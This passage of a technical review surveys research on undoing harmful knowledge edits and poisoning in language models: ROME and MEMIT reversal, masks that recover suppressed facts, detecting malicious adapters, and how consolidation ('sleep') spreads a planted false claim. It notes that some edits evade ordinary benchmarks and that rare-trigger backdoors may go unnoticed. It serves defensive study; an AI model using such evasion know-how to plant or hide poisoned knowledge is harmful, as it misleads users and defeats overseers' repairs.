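|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | – | – | 81 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | – | 59 | 59 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 55 | 47 | 49 |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 75 | 67 | – |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 64 | 63 | 62 |

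MEMIT again needed many more deletions as the number of edits grew. On Qwen2.5, the best k rose from 33 for one edit to 1,065 for a thousand edits made together.

### Reversing one edit among many

Deleting whole components removes good edits along with harmful ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to undo only the edits a defender has identified as harmful. They suspected that each edit occupies only some entries of the large singular vectors, so different edits could share a component and still be separable.

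The program multiplies every entry of these vectors by a gate between 0 and 1, then rescales each vector to its original length. It trains the gates on reworded prompts about the harmful facts, aiming to match the output of a model with the large components deleted, which stands in for the missing original. A penalty discourages changes at any token except the last one of the subject's name, where methods such as ROME write. Without this penalty, the share of other edits that survived on GPT2-XL fell from 74% to 23%.

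The researchers made 100 edits in each model and reversed 50. They compared the gates with a simpler repair, which uses AlphaEdit to overwrite the harmful answers with the estimated original ones. The table gives percentages for facts from CounterFact, the benchmark of false statements.

| | Gates: selected edits reversed | Gates: other edits kept | New edit: selected edits reversed | New edit: other edits kept |
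|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 96 | 74 | 85 | 85 |
| ROME, Mistral-7B | 84 | 90 | 81 | 94 |
| ROME, Llama 3 | 76 | 84 | 76 | 91 |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 82 | 84 | 79 | 90 |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 62 | 70 | 65 | 84 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 | 59 | 55 | 59 | 77 |

Both repairs are far more selective than deleting whole components, which kept only 21% to 48% of the other edits. But the gates have no clear advantage over writing a new edit. The new edit always kept more of the other facts here, while the gates usually did better on ZsRE, another set of facts. On GPT2-XL, for example, the gates kept 77% of the other ROME edits on ZsRE, and the new edit kept 47%. The reversal figures overstate the repairs' effect, because the edited models already gave the original answer to 21% to 47% of the reworded prompts.

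Reversing edits one at a time disturbed the other edited facts much less than reversing many together. With ROME on GPT2-XL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outputs for those other facts before and after the repair was 0.06 for single reversals and 0.50 when 50 edits were reversed together.

All of this requires a list of harmful facts. Jiang and colleagues left finding those facts to other methods and did not test what happens when the list contains mistakes.

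### The old fact under the edit

Reversal can work only if the model still contains the original answer. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that it usually does. They trained a single mask, a grid of ones and zeros that deletes selected weights from an edited matrix, on 3,000 different ROME edits. They applied it to 1,700 edits that were not used in training but covered the same ten kinds of fact.

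Depending on the model, the mask made the original answer more probable than the edited one for 68% to 82% of the unseen edits. A similar mask for MEMIT succeeded on 70% to 78%. These masks deleted between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one layer. Under a stricter test, in which the model's top prediction had to match the original model's, the success rate was 60% to 78%.

One mask can reverse many unrelated edits, which suggests that the edits share a mechanism. In GPT2-XL, the edited layer pushed towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as the same layer normally pushed towards the original one. Attention in later layers then copied this signal forward, while the later feed-forward networks behaved much as before. The mask removed the excess attention, and the old answer returned. Applying the mask while ROME was making an edit reduced ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%.

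Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress knowledge without erasing it. A defender may therefore be able to recover a true fact that an edit has replaced. But when a defender uses an edit to correct a falsehood, the falsehood may remain in the model, and a later change could bring it back. If the model had no information about a person before the edit, there would be no old answer to recover.

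The mask is more useful as evidence about how edits work than as a repair tool, because training it requires the original model, and a defender who has that model can copy the original matrix back.

### Edits of an unknown kind

A defender may not know whether anyone has edited the model, or how. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, trained a small classifier to tell edited facts from unedited ones using the model's outputs and internal representations. It detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, but such classifiers need training for each editing method and generalize poorly to methods they weren't trained on.

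Ordinary tests are unlikely to raise suspicion. After ROME wrote false facts into Llama 3, the model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell only from 62.2% to 61.1%. A more specific test did show damage, with only 42% of answers to selected unrelated questions left unchanged. WISE planted the false facts just as successfully but left 100% of those answers unchanged, so isolating edits in side memory removes this clue.

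Finetuning presents a different problem because it usually makes small changes throughout the model, so there may be no single matrix to examine or unusually large component to delete. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave AI models the weights of other language models as plain text and asked them to find a poisoned or malicious one without running any code. When the poisoned model was a clean model with a little extra training, OpenAI's Astra mostly pointed to the output weights for the token that ends a text and wrongly concluded that the model had learned to stop early.

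Confining harmful updates to adapters did not make the weights much easier to interpret. Given a base model and two adapters, Astra picked the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 pairs, and guessing would do at least that well only about 1% of the time. But no model found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

Defenders are more likely to succeed if they have examples of what they want to remove. *AI Engram*, the method that divides a weight matrix into one part per concept, can subtract finetuned knowledge without a log or a copy of the earlier weights, but it needs sample inputs for both the unwanted content and the content to keep. On a small Llama model finetuned on TOFU, it scored 0.96 for removing memorized text, where a model that never saw the text scores 1. It took about two minutes, while methods that retrain the model took tens of minutes and roughly 30 times as much computation.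 Its privacy score, which reflects whether traces of the deleted data remain detectable, was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the best retraining method.

If the developer saves the weights between training stages, the changes between saves can serve as evidence. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting a poisoned task from its task vector, the change in weights that the task caused. The paper studies poisoning with standard image corruptions, which are very different from a false sentence hidden among thousands of true ones.

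### Restoring a full snapshot

A full snapshot reverses any change to dense weights exactly, whether it came from ROME, AlphaEdit or a month of ordinary training. The defender only has to choose a copy from before the change, without needing to find or understand what changed. The singular-value results show that many single edits can also be reversed without a snapshot, though only approximately. Mao and colleagues consider edits to weights difficult to revert without the original model state, which is too pessimistic for these edits.

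Restoring an old copy of the weights discards everything the model learned afterwards, which is usually a bigger problem than storing the copies. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 100 copies would take a manageable 1.6 TB. But suppose a developer trains all the weights every day and discovers on day 30 that a document from day 3 was fraudulent. Restoring the copy from the end of day 2 discards 28 days of learning, and replaying the good data means repeating almost the whole month's training.

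A developer who uses ROME for legitimate updates can keep a much smaller record. For Llama 3, u and h together contain 18,432 numbers, about 37 KB per edit, and subtracting uhᵀ removes the edit from the matrix. As with slots, later edits complicate this. If a later edit made the key k₂ retrieve the value v₂, then after the subtraction k₂ retrieves

v₂ − u(hᵀk₂)

The error is zero if hᵀk₂ is zero, and probably small for unrelated subjects. For two facts about the same person, k₂ may be almost the same as k, and the subtraction would then badly damage the later edit.

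Dense weights can therefore support precise repairs when the developer uses a known editing method and keeps records. Isolated memory lets the defender repair updates made by ordinary training with similar precision. The weights outside the memory are frozen, which gives the defender a permanent baseline. A difference inside the memory must come from a later write, and a difference anywhere else is a sign of tampering. In a model that trains all its weights daily, a malicious edit would be one small change among many legitimate ones.

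Restoring an isolated memory also discards less, because it removes only later changes to the same adapter or slots. This advantage is small for a single ROME edit, which a defender can often undo anyway. It is much larger when the harm came from training on mixed data, because none of these methods can separate one harmful lesson from the rest of such an update using the dense weights alone.

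## Google's sleep framework: consolidating new memories into lasting parameters

Restoring an isolated memory undoes a harmful write only if the write is still in that memory. Some designs treat the isolated memory as temporary storage and later train its content into longer-lasting parameters, a step researchers call consolidation. *The sleep framework*, an October 2026 Google Research blog post by Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni, presents such a design as a way for a released model to keep absorbing facts without losing old abilities. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

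### What happens during sleep

The framework alternates between a wake phase, in which the model reads new input, and a sleep phase, in which it reads little or none. It builds on an earlier design, which Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* describes as a spectrum of memory modules that update at different rates. Attention is the fastest, because it holds only the current context. After it comes a chain of feed-forward blocks, each of which updates once every C steps of input:

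θ ← θ − Σ ηₜgₜ

Here gₜ is the gradient from the input at step t, ηₜ is the learning rate, and the sum covers the last C steps. One illustration in the paper has a fast, a middle and a slow block, which update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps.

An update can overwrite what a block already holds. Just before each one, the program therefore passes the block's knowledge on to the next slower block:

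1. The program computes the faster block's update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a new low-rank expert, similar to a LoRA adapter, to the slower block. It trains only this expert, until the model with the update imitates the model without it.
3. It applies the update, switches on the new expert, and resets the low-rank experts that the faster block had gained in earlier sleeps.

The second step is a form of distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). All the training text comes from the model itself. The teacher and student both write passages, and training reduces the difference between their predictions on this text. Training also gives the student the beginnings of the teacher's passages and rewards it for finishing them as the teacher did. Because this reward measures only agreement with the teacher, a student that replaced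 a false statement with the truth would lose reward.

In the second stage of sleep, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, the model writes practice texts with the new material in its context. The program selects the texts with the highest gradient-based scores, plus a few at random. It then finetunes a separate copy of the model on each selected text and rewards the model for texts that improved the copy's performance.

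### Learning from its own text

To test the whole process, Behrouz and colleagues gave models passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and later asked questions without showing the passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. SEAL is an earlier method in which a model also learns to write its own training data.

| | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
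| Finetuned without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, with four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Removing the dreaming stage eliminated 13.2 of the 17 points gained from a single passage. Most of the learning therefore depended on text the model had written, which a log of outside documents would omit.

The framework also improved reasoning. Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.6% for a rival self-distillation method. On eight held-out visual puzzles, a small Llama model succeeded 80% of the time, against 72.5% with SEAL. Models also learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, one after the other. A version with three consolidation stages did almost as well as when it learned each language alone, while a model that relied on its context lost most of its gains. Consolidation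 would presumably also preserve a false claim as the model learned new material.

### Following one false claim

Suppose that at step 400 the model reads the fraudulent page about the cat in *Rising Damp*, and that it has the three blocks in the illustration. The main experiments measure learning and retention, not deletion, but the published design implies roughly this sequence:

- **Step 400.** The claim is in the model's context, and the page's gradient enters the sums for all three blocks. The model tells a user that the cat's name is Moscow, and the user saves the answer in a file.
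- **Step 500.** The context ends, and the program distils it into a low-rank expert in the fast block.
- **Step 1,000.** The program distils the fast block's knowledge into a new expert in the middle block, then resets the first expert.
- **Step 5,000.** The program distils the middle block, which has gained about five experts by then, into one new expert in the slow block.

A defender who learns of the fraud at step 700 can reset the first expert and take the page's gradient out of the sums. At step 1,200, resetting that expert would do nothing, because the program has already emptied it. The claim could by then be in five other places:

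| Possible copy | How the claim got there | Record needed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights of the fast block | The update at step 1,000 included the page's gradient | The earlier weights and the order of the data |
| New expert in the middle block | The teacher believed the claim | The teacher's version and the date of the sleep |
| Sums waiting to update the middle and slow blocks | The program added the page's gradient at step 400 | The page's gradient, or the data to recompute the sums |
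| Practice texts, and any weights trained on them | The model wrote them after reading the page | The texts, the model version, and the training runs that used them |
| Answers and files outside the model | The model used the claim before anyone removed it | A log of outputs and where they went |

A defender could easily overlook the sums waiting to be applied. Even if they clean every parameter at step 1,200, the claim could return at step 5,000, when the middle block's scheduled update applies its waiting sum.

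Searching the practice texts for "Moscow" could also miss some of them, just as a search for "cat" would have missed the number sequences that led a model to prefer cats.

After step 5,000, a single expert in the slow block holds material from about five windows of input. Deleting that expert to remove a harmful update would also discard everything useful from those windows. The smaller experts that kept the windows separate no longer exist unless the developer saved them. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar process that converts recent context into weights and then clears the cache that attention reads from, so the first copy is also deleted by design.

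### Cortex

*Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ByteDance and Zhejiang University, describes a method that folds each write into the model's standard layers. Given a text, the model writes questions the text might help answer, then answers them with the text in view. The program then trains new feed-forward parameters until the model gives similar answers without the text. The Synaptic version adds low-rank changes to existing matrices, and the Structural version adds new neurons.

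The choice affects how a developer can remove an update. Structural neurons still have their own rows and columns in the wider matrices, so a developer who logged their positions could delete them. A Synaptic change is added to the existing weights, like an adapter merged into the base model, so a developer can subtract it only if they saved a copy of the change.

Zhang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 50 changed facts in sequence. The Structural version added one neuron per layer for each fact. After all 50, it kept 88.9% of the improvement the model showed with the source texts in its context, and 99.8% of the model's original performance on other tasks. ROME, the best of the older editing methods in this test, kept 28.5% of the improvement.

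Each write froze the parameters from all earlier writes, but this wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, so the program also rehearsed old questions during each new write. Without rehearsal, accuracy on a fact after 25 later writes averaged 40.5% for Structural and 8.0% for Synaptic. With it, both stayed above 96%. Freezing earlier parameters doesn't freeze the model's function, as Zhang and colleagues observe, because later writes still change the inputs that reach those parameters and what the rest of the model does with their outputs.

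A defender can therefore wrongly conclude that a model has lost a falsehood. In the Synaptic test without rehearsal, the model stopped giving most of the early answers even though the parameters that stored them had not changed. If one of those answers were false, removing the later writes that masked it could bring it back.

Rehearsal can also spread a false answer to later writes. Before each write, the program has the current model answer the old questions and uses its answers as training targets. If write 10 is false, writes 11 to 50 all train on its false answer. They may store little of it, since write 10 already supplies the answer, but the defender can't assume that deleting write 10 is enough. Replaying the 40 later writes from a clean copy would rule out any remaining trace. The sequential version of Cortex discards the source texts and keeps only the questions, so the developer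 would need a separate archive of the texts.

Teaching the model to withhold the falsehood is a poor substitute. When Zhang and colleagues consolidated instructions to refuse questions about particular people or things, GPT-OSS-20B recovered 97% to 100% of the instructions' effect but kept only 76% to 83% of its performance on questions it should still have answered.

### Deleting along recorded links

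The best reply to the problem of copies is to record which items came from which, and to delete along those links. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, built such a system for an AI agent that has a text memory as well as its weights. Its memory is a dependency graph, in which links run from each original record to the summaries, reflections and other entries that the agent derived from it. For a set F of records to delete, the affected entries are

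Dep(F) = {v : some record m in F leads to v through the links}

The system first puts the records in F on a blocklist, which keeps them out of search results. It then follows the links and uses reference counts to separate entries that depend only on F from those that also have other sources. It deletes the entries that depend only on F, updates the counts of the others, and records each step in a tamper-evident log.

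On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy through the memory fell from 78% to 14% for deleted records and rose from 54% to 56% for the others. On two other medical datasets, accuracy for deleted records fell from 84% to 30% and from 68% to 26%. In a test that stored, queried and deleted records during a conversation, the retrieval rate for deleted records fell from 100% to zero.

Reference counts suit privacy requests better than safety repairs. If an agent wrote a summary from three pages and one was fraudulent, reference counting keeps the summary because two good sources remain, even though it may contain the false claim. A defender should have the agent rewrite the summary from the two good pages.

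The graph also doesn't cover the weights, so Wang and colleagues use a separate training step that makes the model's outputs on the deleted examples resemble those of a randomly initialized model. When they cleaned only the text memory, the agent still answered 85.7% of the supposedly forgotten MedQA questions correctly, compared with 89.3% before any deletion and 73.0% after they cleaned both the memory and the weights. Some of the remaining correct answers may come from general medical knowledge. The training step suppresses answers without tracing which update stored them, so it can't replace the links missing from the graph.

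Extending the graph into the weights is difficult because almost everything becomes connected. A summary depends only on the few records the agent read to write it, but a consolidated expert depends on everything its teacher had learned. In the *Rising Damp* example, the program creates ten experts in the middle block and two in the slow block by step 10,000, all from teachers that had already learned from the fraudulent page. Following every link would mean deleting all twelve experts and undoing every weight update since step 400, which amounts to restoring a snapshot of the whole model.

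To delete less, the defender has to know how much each expert depends on the page, which a plain link doesn't record. While the experts remain separate, the defender could estimate this by switching them off one at a time and measuring the probability of the false answer.

A developer could also keep the graph sparse by consolidating each group of sources separately. The teacher would have only that group's temporary memories attached, and each group would get its own expert, much like an adapter trained on one slice of the data. But the model would then miss some of the connections between subjects that sleep is supposed to create.

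### A waiting period

Holding each write in temporary memory for a minimum time before consolidating it would also limit the copies. This is a proposal, not part of the published framework. The framework's fixed schedule doesn't guarantee such a delay, because the fast block consolidates every 1,000 steps and a page read at step 990 would wait only ten steps. Enforcing the delay would also require keeping recent writes out of the teacher and their gradients out of the slower blocks' sums.

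The right length depends on how quickly people discover bad writes. If discoveries came at a constant rate, with an average delay of ten days, the share found within w days would be 1 − e^(−w/10). That is about 10% after one day, 50% after a week and 95% after 30 days.

Before a new memory is consolidated, the defender could switch it off and on, compare the model's answers, and check the source texts. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process, also called "dreaming", that helps Claude models organize their memory and correct mistakes. A developer could run a similar review before each consolidation.

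Waiting 30 days to consolidate new memories would require a temporary memory large enough to hold 30 days of learning, but sleep is designed to free that space regularly. The model would also keep using the unconsolidated writes in its answers, so the developer would have to label those answers and exclude them from later training data. A backdoor with a rare trigger might produce no complaints even in a year.
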